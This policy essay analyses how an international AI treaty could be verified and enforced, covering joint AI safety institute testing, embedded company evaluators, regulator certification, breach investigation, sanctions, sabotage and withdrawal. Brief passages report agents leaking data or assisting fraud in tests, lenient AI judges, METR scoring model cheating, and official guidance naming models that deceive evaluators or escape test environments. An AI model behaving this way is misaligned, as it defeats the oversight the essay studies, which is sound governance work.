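The network has run three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, members tested the same model on two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results, as Singapore AISI describes. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The third, published in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents.

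In one half of the third exercise, agents in nine languages faced about 1,500 tasks that could lead them to leak sensitive information or assist fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two models behaved safely about 57 and 35 percent of the time in their best languages. The institutes also had two AI models judge the agents' behaviour. These judges disagreed with human markers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. A Verifier that relied on AI judges to save money would therefore tend to miss unsafe behaviour.

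The other half tested two models on computer security problems. Faults in the test software affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety threshold. One model also became less accurate when the testers raised a setting that makes answers more random, while the other barely changed. Two governments could therefore follow the same written test honestly, choose different settings and disagree about which country's model was more dangerous.

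These results make the network a good candidate to write the rules of the review. In 2026 it completed its first guide to best practice, which covers how to choose settings, define scoring criteria and get the best performance out of a model. METR had no agreed scoring rule to follow when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and its three ways of treating cheating gave very different results.

As a Verifier, the network is much weaker. It has no power to enter a data centre or demand a safety case, and each institute sees only what developers and its own laws allow. The institutes are also parts of governments. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American institute, CAISI, says that CAISI "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, so it may have limited experience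 of joint testing with the other members.

The institutes' resources differ too. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own. Published figures for the American institute conflict, so its funding is hard to compare. Poorer members may need outside help to take part as equals.

Admitting China would make the network more acceptable but might slow its work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups for writing standards. It rates a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a group built around the United States and China high on expertise and medium on speed and legitimacy. The paper suggests using the second group for standards that build trust, such as incident response plans,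 and leaving safety thresholds to the like-minded countries. But the example clause requires China to accept the standard for a safety case, so an American-led group could at most produce a first draft.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. The precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.

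An embedded evaluator would have better access to a declared training run than any other candidate. The evaluator could see when the run started, whether reviewers had finished reviewing the safety case by then, and whether staff later changed the plan. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". But an evaluator at Anthropic would learn nothing about a secret run at another company or in a military laboratory.

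Anthropic's first arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, is fairly generous. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

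Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that his company would adopt them too. In thezvi's view, the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November fall short of this. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

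The companies choose their own evaluators, and who should pay them is still unsettled. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations and is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's own criteria rule out financial or operational dependence, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, so the company at least needs to explain its partnership with Accenture.

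An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR accepts no money for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models and could stop. So far this has not prevented METR from criticizing them. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A few months later, Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices. Both deserve credit, but a treaty should not depend on companies choosing to keep giving access to evaluators who criticize them.

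The people evaluators need to interview can be vulnerable too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A treaty could protect these conversations the way whistleblower laws protect reports to the authorities.

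Some critics reject the whole approach as self-regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Others doubt that the teams are big enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He added that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

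Legislation could address much of this by having every frontier developer pay into a common fund. A public body would use the fund to appoint evaluators, deciding how many there are and moving them between companies every few years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future American law.

A law would not make American evaluators acceptable to the Chinese government, though. Amodei's plan would slow AI development while restricting chip sales to China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. To rely on embedded evaluators, Chinese officials would have to trust an American non-profit that works inside an American company with that company's permission. For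 the example clause, embedded evaluators are therefore better as a source of evidence for another Verifier than as the Verifier.

### Certifying the national regulators

The fifth candidate is an arrangement in which an International AI Organisation would certify states and national regulators would supervise companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed it in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), comparing the organisation with the bodies that oversee standards in civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

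Trade restrictions would give even a government that cared little about AI safety a reason to regulate its companies well enough to be certified. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so a country could not stay certified while trading freely with uncertified jurisdictions.

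This threat works best against countries that need the others more than the others need them. A small exporter would suffer badly if it lost the European market. But the United States hosts most of the world's AI clusters, so a club that expelled it would cut its own members off from most advanced AI. The banned goods would also be hard to identify if most companies used AI somewhere in their work.

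Harack and colleagues expect Provers to prefer indirect checks of this kind, which keep their most valuable secrets inside the country. They expect Verifiers to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information. As a variation, countries could send experts to assess each other's regulators, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering.

Aviation shows how indirect assurance can fail without any conspiracy. Most countries relied on American regulators' approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and those regulators had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did.

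To check the example clause, assessors could read a sample of the regulator's files, question its staff and watch a review in progress. They would probably notice if the regulator approved everything within a day, but they would not find a run that the government had kept out of the files.

Certification also requires governments to have the legal power to certify, and some have more than others. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require access to the model and its source code, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must also notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. But the law applies to models on the European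 market, and it does not require developers to wait for a review before training.

The United States has the leading developers but much weaker federal powers over them. The White House Accord of September 2026, as quoted by CNBC, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary. Illinois has an audit law, but other countries negotiate with the federal government, which could not use one state's law to certify that it supervises developers itself.

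China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these companies may have to pass security assessments and file with the authorities before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. No outside evaluator has a right to stay in the laboratory during development. Official guidance recommends that developers check safety during training, and lists models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments as risks, but it is not legally binding.

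So none of these systems could enforce the example clause today. The European and Chinese rules mostly apply once a model reaches the market or the public, whereas the clause applies before the model exists. Each government would need a new law that required developers to submit a safety case and wait for review, and that let officials stop a training run that had not been reviewed.

### Combining them, and checking the Verifier

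Since each candidate fails at least one test badly, a workable system would probably combine several. For the example clause, the national regulator could appoint the reviewers and keep the full safety case at home. Embedded evaluators chosen by the regulator, not the company, could confirm that the run matched the plan. A joint American and Chinese team could operate the neutral data centre and compare the hashes. Each government would also keep using its own satellites and spies to look for undeclared sites.

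The embedded evaluators would have a good chance of noticing if a developer lied to its own government. If the government took part in the deception, the evaluators and the regulator might both fail, because they work under its laws. The joint team and foreign intelligence would not fail for that reason.

There is a small precedent for dividing the work between public and private bodies. The American institute chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The two would design tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could share the results with institutes in other countries. A treaty would have to make that sharing compulsory. Its members would also need to reconsider the evaluators regularly, because their ownership can change. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models,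 bought 49 percent of Scale.

The Verifier needs supervision too, because it could steal secrets, favour one side or be bad at its job. Harack and colleagues address theft most fully. Under their scheme, either side could erase the neutral data centre's memory in an emergency. They think a neutral country would be one of the best hosts, and that having several centres in different countries would prevent any host from threatening to close the only one. The parties could also move some of their ordinary AI work into these centres over time. A state that left the agreement would then risk losing the chips there, so the others could be more confident that it intended to stay.

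To guard against bias, an agreement could adopt a rule like the one that lets METR publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. If a Prover refused to show inspectors something, the inspectors could announce the refusal without revealing what was withheld. Other governments could then tell whether a finding of compliance was based on everything the inspectors had asked to see.

Competence is easier to measure. Each government could plant harmless discrepancies in its own records, such as chips listed in the wrong building, and see whether the inspectors found them. If the inspectors found 20 out of 20, the government could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about 14 percent of discrepancies of that kind. Agreements where a lead would be decisive require inspectors to catch at least 90 percent, and showing this with the same confidence would take 29 successes out of 29.

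A cheating government might claim that a real violation was one of these tests. To prevent this, the government would have to give the other parties a cryptographic commitment to the list of planted errors beforehand. The rules would also have to keep those errors far too small to hide a training run. Inspectors who are good at finding misplaced chips may still miss a kind of cheating that nobody thought to plant.

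## What would follow evidence of a breach

Suppose a declared data centre in the United States has 60,000 AI chips. Its operator reports that 50,000 of them are answering customers' questions and 10,000 are idle. At about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the working chips should need 60 megawatts, but the inspectors' meters have shown an average of 72 megawatts for a month. The extra 12 megawatts is about what the chips reported as idle would use if they were working too.

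When evidence of a breach emerges, someone has to find out what happened, someone has to judge whether it broke the agreement, and the other parties have to decide how to respond. Governments often treat these steps as one, because a government that already wants to punish a rival has little patience for innocent explanations.

### Finding out what happened

The evidence could have several innocent explanations. A heatwave may have made the cooling system work harder, or a meter may be faulty. A customer may have rented the idle chips without the operator updating its report. The armed forces may be using them for something secret but permitted. But somebody may also be training a model that no reviewer has heard of.

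Baker lists steps a Verifier could take, from least to most burdensome: ask for clarification, investigate the specific problem, apply more intrusive checks to a small part of the site, and demand a temporary pause. In this case a pause would be a good test. Inspectors could ask the operator to switch off the 10,000 chips it says are idle, which would barely disrupt an honest operator. If the site's power use then fell by 12 megawatts, the inspectors would know that the chips had been working, but not what they had been used for.

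The draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a timetable for such questions. The questioned government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, a majority of the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council voted at once, inspectors could be on site about a week after the concern was raised.

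The Chemical Weapons Convention separates challenge inspections from any verdict. An inspection has the "sole purpose of determining facts", and the inspected state has both a right and an obligation to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

### Judging whether it was a breach

Suppose the operator admits that a customer used the 10,000 chips to train a model. In a month, the chips would have done about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the example clause, and they would need about 290 days to reach it. Whether the customer broke the clause depends on how long the run was going to last, which no meter can measure. The false report that the chips were idle would breach the duty to declare, but this would be much less serious than breaking the clause.

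The judges would also have to decide who was responsible. Baker asks how to tell whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government stood behind a company's violation. One possible answer is to require host governments to report violations on their territory. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international Verifier does, so failing to report it would count against that government.

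The IAEA has the longest experience of such judgements. Findlay (2016) explains in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the agency's procedure is automatic on paper. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who reports it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which reports it to the UN Security Council. In practice the governments on the Board decide, and the agency's members have never tried to agree on a definition of non-compliance.

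In 2003 the Bush administration wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, to trigger a referral to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and preferred to avoid it. The agency's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, took legal advice and reported "breaches" instead, although his lawyers saw no difference in meaning. The agency's Board declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006, as MyJoyOnline recounts. In the cases of Romania and Libya, the Board reported to the Council "for information purposes only", and the Council did nothing.

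In its next finding against Iran, in June 2025, the Board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself non-compliance, according to the text quoted by the Saudi Gazette. The agency could not show that Iran had diverted nuclear material, only that it was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. An AI agreement could usefully treat non-cooperation the same way. If the operator refused to switch off its idle chips, the refusal would be the breach, and nobody would have to prove what the chips had computed.

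The Board took another 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council, voting 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026, with Russia and China against. Both can veto any action by the Council, so UN penalties are unlikely, as CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* points out. A referral can still lead to sanctions when the great powers agree. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

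An AI agreement could not count on that, because the United States and China have vetoes of their own. Iran needs a permanent member of the Security Council to veto a resolution for it, but either frontier country could veto one itself. The book's draft avoids this by giving the decision to an Executive Council of 15 states, where the Security Council's five permanent members have seats but no veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the related MIRI draft, allows the United States and China each to block its council. If that power covers findings of breach, the council could never rule against either country without that country's consent. The book's draft would produce more honest verdicts, but the United States and China, whose participation matters most, are more likely to sign the MIRI draft.

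### Inspections that nobody requests

A right to demand inspections is of little use if governments see too many drawbacks to using it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and no party has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for one. In April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, partly because one of its targets was questionable.

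Andersson Sundén and colleagues call this the "state-accusation bottleneck", and their automatic triggers are meant to avoid it. In the example, a gap of 12 megawatts that lasted a month would trigger an inspection of the site without China having to accuse the United States.

The objection is that automatic triggers would produce many false accusations. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, monthly checks would produce about 60 false alarms a year in a country with 100 honest sites. That is three times the maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year that the book's draft allows in any one country. A rival could also deliberately cause more false alarms by tampering with a meter or by pressing for a tolerance that its own type of chip meets. Newspapers might treat each inspection as a sign of guilt.

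Supporters can reply that if no state requests an inspection, no state is making an accusation. That seems right if the inspections are routine and confidential and the trigger only starts an inquiry. A majority of the Council could keep the power to cancel an inspection, and governments would still have to decide for themselves whether there had been a breach. Most of the difficulty lies in calibrating the triggers, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave to later work.

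Penalties can be automatic too. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback", under which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. France, Germany and Britain triggered the mechanism in August 2025, but China and Russia reject this as illegal and say that the sanctions lapsed that October. The sanctions committee did not meet in the year after its restoration, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In September 2026, China and Russia vetoed an extension of UN monitoring of the sanctions, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. The snapback avoided a veto on imposing sanctions, but it could not make unwilling governments enforce them.

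### From a question to an attack

Suppose the judges decide that the data centre in the example did host an unreviewed run, and that the American government knew. The table lists the possible responses, from mild to severe. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Response | Would it deter a frontier country? | Could it cause a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Hardly | No, though a cheat gains time |
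| Closer inspection | Somewhat, because it exposes secrets and makes the next violation harder | Only if the host turns inspectors away |
| Loss of shared benefits, such as joint safety research | Little, since frontier countries supply most of them | No |
| Denial of chips | China more than the United States, and slowly | It could provoke economic retaliation |
| Exclusion from trade | Yes, if the other countries held together | It could start a trade war |
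| Suspension by the other parties | Yes, if it fears a race | It could restart the race |
| Protective actions, including sabotage and military force | Only if it believed the threat | Yes, possibly a nuclear one |

Denying a country new chips works slowly because the chips it already owns keep running, and a 100-day training run could be over before the shortage affected it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests faster methods, such as revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or having chips deactivate themselves when they exceed a limit on computation. These would affect a hidden run within days if the chips had the necessary hardware. But a frontier country would have to fill its data centres with chips that an outside body could switch off, and a mistaken order could also shut down services that hospitals and banks depend on.

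Trade exclusion has the same weakness that already limits certification schemes, because expelling the United States would cut the other members off from most advanced AI.

Suspension is the most believable penalty, because it needs nobody's permission. China could announce that its own developers would skip reviews until the United States had accounted for the run. If the American government joined because it feared a race, this would threaten it with one. But China would then be training models without review, which is the danger the agreement was supposed to reduce. Suspension can also end a treaty. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either. A smaller penalty, such as skipping one review for each run the other side hid, might keep the rest of the agreement in force.

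Protective actions are the last resort in the book's draft treaty. If there is credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should come first except in emergencies. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

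Under this procedure, a single government both decides whether the evidence is credible and acts on it, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The draft also assumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so the owner would have broken the limit before its government's five days to explain ran out. The drafters would say this is why they allow for emergencies, but a power reading that could still come from a faulty meter would not justify bombing a data centre.

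A promise not to retaliate is also unlikely to hold between nuclear powers. It does not bind countries outside the treaty, whose data centres the draft would also allow parties to attack.

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would know that its rivals could disable any project that threatened them. The paper recommends that the powers agree in advance on the steps from espionage to open attack, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that they improve their cyberattacks so that they need missiles less.

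*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a threat requires the forbidden activity to be clear and observable, and the state making the threat to be both able and willing to carry it out. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to get in. The paper adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has typically occurred in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the concern that somebody in the chain of command will always have missed the message about where the limits are. It describes escalation, even to nuclear war, as a serious drawback of this kind of deterrence, but finds that an unrestrained race raises the same risk and leaves open which is worse.

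Military force can make verification harder, as it did in Iran. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the damaged ones. The IAEA has since been unable to check a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. After further strikes in 2026, Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran had other reasons to keep inspectors out, and the strikes destroyed much of its nuclear programme, but the agency now knows less about what remains. An attack on a data centre might leave other states knowing even less, because a copy of the model's weights could survive it.

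### Leaving the agreement

A country under pressure may also withdraw from an agreement. The Russian news site The Insider reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts called on the country's leadership on 12 November 2026 to consider withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, citing "extraordinary events". Not all states have recognised the withdrawal, and lawyers still debate it, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

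The book's draft lets a party withdraw on similar grounds with 12 months' notice. How much warning this gives depends on when the training starts. For a run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 100 days on 29,000 chips:

| When the run starts | Time between the notice and the finished model |
|---|---|
| When the notice period ends | 465 days |
| On the day of the notice | 100 days |
| 60 days before the notice | 40 days |
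| 100 days before the notice, or earlier | None |

Only the first of these would be lawful. It would give about 190 days if the notice period were three months instead of 12. The other rows don't depend on notice, so a long notice period is useful only if inspectors stay until it ends and can detect a run that starts early.

A frontier country could also use more chips. A million could in principle do the same computation in about three days, although no developer could coordinate them perfectly. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem in the MIRI draft, which lets existing chips stay in use. They estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They leave the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and rely instead on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

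The book's draft is stricter with a country that leaves. Before the 12 months are over, the country must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and other states can still take protective actions against it afterwards. This would give other states real security, but the United States or China would have to give up most of an industry to withdraw. Neither is likely to ratify such a clause, and a government that had ratified it might prefer to break the agreement without giving notice.

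The example clause gives governments less reason to withdraw, because they can let a run go ahead against the reviewers' advice. A government might still withdraw to hide a run or spare its developers the delay. Negotiators could therefore ask for 12 months' notice with inspections throughout, and require any run that starts before the exit date to stay open to verification until it ends. A government that waited for the exit date would then give the others the full 465 days, and one that started a run earlier would have to do so under inspection or in secret.

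## How duties could be divided between frontier and non-frontier countries

The United States and China are currently the only countries with much reason to withdraw from the example clause, because only they have very large training runs that they might want to hide or speed up. Most other countries could sign it without changing anything they do. But large training runs also depend on the countries that make the chips and supply the electricity, and these countries may notice a breach before the developer's own government does.

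### Five roles instead of two groups

The part a country plays in building and using AI largely determines which promises it can keep, so it is a more useful basis for dividing duties than whether the country is frontier or non-frontier. The frontier/non-frontier division puts Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips, in the same group as a country with no data centres.

| Role | Examples | Duties it could carry |
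|---|---|---|
| Developing frontier models | United States, China | Have safety cases reviewed before large runs, declare the runs, admit verification, report incidents |
| Making chips or chip equipment | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Register AI chips and chip-making machines at the factory, report sales, refuse exports to countries in breach |
| Hosting data centres | Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | Register large sites, identify their customers, admit inspectors, stop runs that nobody has reviewed |
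| Releasing less capable models | France | Test for listed dangerous capabilities before release, above all before publishing weights |
| Only using AI | Most countries | Name an office to receive warnings, keep logs of intrusions, report harm |

A country would take on the duties of every role it plays, so the United States would have all the duties. Those in the last row are light, but they matter because a victim's logs may be the only evidence outside the control of the developer and its government.

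Trade figures are a poor guide to these roles. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, published by HeadTopics, cites 2025 statistics showing that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explains that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. A treaty that assigned duties based on sales revenue would treat Singapore as one of the world's largest chip hosts.

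### Four ways to divide the duties

The simplest approach is to give every party the same duties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, no party may keep chemical weapons, however powerful it is. Governments value this kind of equality, and it leaves no member country where the forbidden work is legal. A country with no large training runs would also have little to do under a duty to review them. But every party would need new laws, a register and trained officials, whatever its level of AI activity. If only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI, about 160 others would have to make these preparations without any such data centres to supervise.

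Duties could instead begin when an activity crosses a threshold, whoever carries it out. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a compute threshold keeps the burden small, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. A country would take on new duties when activity there crossed the threshold, without a new negotiation, and no country would have to accept an inferior status. The number of countries affected depends on where the threshold is set. At 10^26 FLOP, the duties would fall on a handful of companies. At 10^21, the lowest threshold in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, they would apply to about a month's work on a single H100, which a university in almost any country could do.

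A third approach combines a named list of countries with a bargain between them and the rest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. This approach is attractive because countries that give something up can see what they get for it. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the five still have their weapons.

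Lists also go out of date. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). Close allies could buy almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing, and a middle tier that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates had national quotas. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally abolished the rule in November 2026. A list of frontier countries might last longer, because frontier models are expensive. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. However, other developers can reproduce last year's capabilities for much less money, so the list could stay accurate while dangerous capabilities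 spread to countries not on it.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, gives countries common duties with different deadlines. Developing countries that used little of these gases got ten extra years, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps them switch to substitutes. The parties also restrict trade in the gases with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has joined. The argument for this approach is that it is fair, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and could best afford to repair it. Much the same is true of the risks from frontier AI.

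The comparison with ozone fails on timing. Ozone damage builds up from many small emissions, so the world could tolerate a few more years of them from poor countries. But a single training run might be dangerous, and it could finish in 100 days. If a country had ten extra years before it had to stop unreviewed runs, it would attract developers who wanted to avoid review. Later deadlines suit duties such as setting up a testing laboratory much better than the duty not to host an unreviewed run.

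### Belfield's chip agreement

Belfield describes an NPT-style bargain in some detail. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check whether countries met them and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later came into compliance could start buying again.

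Suppose Brazil wanted 50,000 such chips, and the agency had adopted the example clause as one of its standards. Brazil would write the clause into its own law, enter the chips in a registry and admit auditors. The agency would then certify Brazil, and the suppliers would ship the chips. If Brazil later allowed an unreviewed run, it would lose access to the next generation of chips.

The plan relies on AI chips having few suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers, while each item under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59. The agreement would need the active participation of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Almost all electronics would be unaffected, since the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A first registry could use reports from six companies,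 including Nvidia and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

Belfield adds that countries could not easily stockpile chips to escape the agreement, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep a country away from the frontier, but it is weaker for the example clause, whose threshold is fixed. Even when much better chips exist, a stockpile of 29,000 H100s will still be able to reach that threshold in 100 days.

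Belfield discusses several objections to the agreement. It would give countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own, though they already have that reason under American export controls. Like the NPT, it could seem to divide countries unfairly into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. China might consider it hostile, but Belfield replies that existing controls already deny China advanced chips, while the agreement would let China get them by providing verified assurances.

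This last reply is the best argument for the proposal, but the bargain would bind the two frontier countries unequally. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so it is hard to imagine them refusing to supply the United States after an adverse finding. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that form it could impose something like the example clause on countries that import chips, but it would leave out China, one of the two countries for which the clause matters most.

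### Three hard cases

The four approaches assign duties differently when a foreign company rents a data centre, when a developer slightly behind the frontier publishes its model's weights, and when AI harms a country that had no part in building or running it.

| Approach | Foreign company's data centre | Weights published months behind the frontier | Country harmed from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
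| Same duties for all | Host and home governments are both responsible, and each may leave the work to the other | Covered if every party must test before release | Any party has a right to be told |
| Duties above a threshold | The host is responsible, but the safety case is abroad | Missed if the run falls just below the threshold | No help unless harm is itself a trigger |
| Named list with a bargain | The listed home government is responsible, but has no officials on the site | Missed if the developer's country is not on the list | Gets only what the bargain includes |
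| Later deadlines and aid | Nobody need stop the run before the host's deadline | The weights may be public before the deadline | Aid may help it investigate, but the developer may owe it no answers |

Suppose a Chinese company rents 29,000 H100-class chips in Malaysia for a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would need about 35 megawatts. By June 2026 Malaysia had agreed to supply data centres with 8.4 gigawatts, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, so the run would use about 0.4 percent of that. Malaysian officials might not notice it, and even if they did, the engineers and the safety case would be in China. The example clause as written would still make Malaysia responsible, because the run is in its jurisdiction.

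Dividing the proof between the two governments would be better. The Chinese government would have the safety case reviewed and issue a signed receipt. The Malaysian government would not let the run start without the receipt, and would let inspectors check that the run matched the plan. Both governments would then be Provers, each for the facts it can establish. If the company's home country had not joined the agreement, Malaysia would have to refuse the run or find reviewers itself.

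Open-weight models, such as Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that such models were about four months behind the frontier. Suppose a frontier developer needed exactly 10^26 FLOP to train a model. If efficiency triples each year, a follower could match it four months later with about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights without any review. If the original took twice as much compute, the follower would need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the clause would still apply. At this lag, the only followers below the threshold would be those matching models that barely exceeded it.

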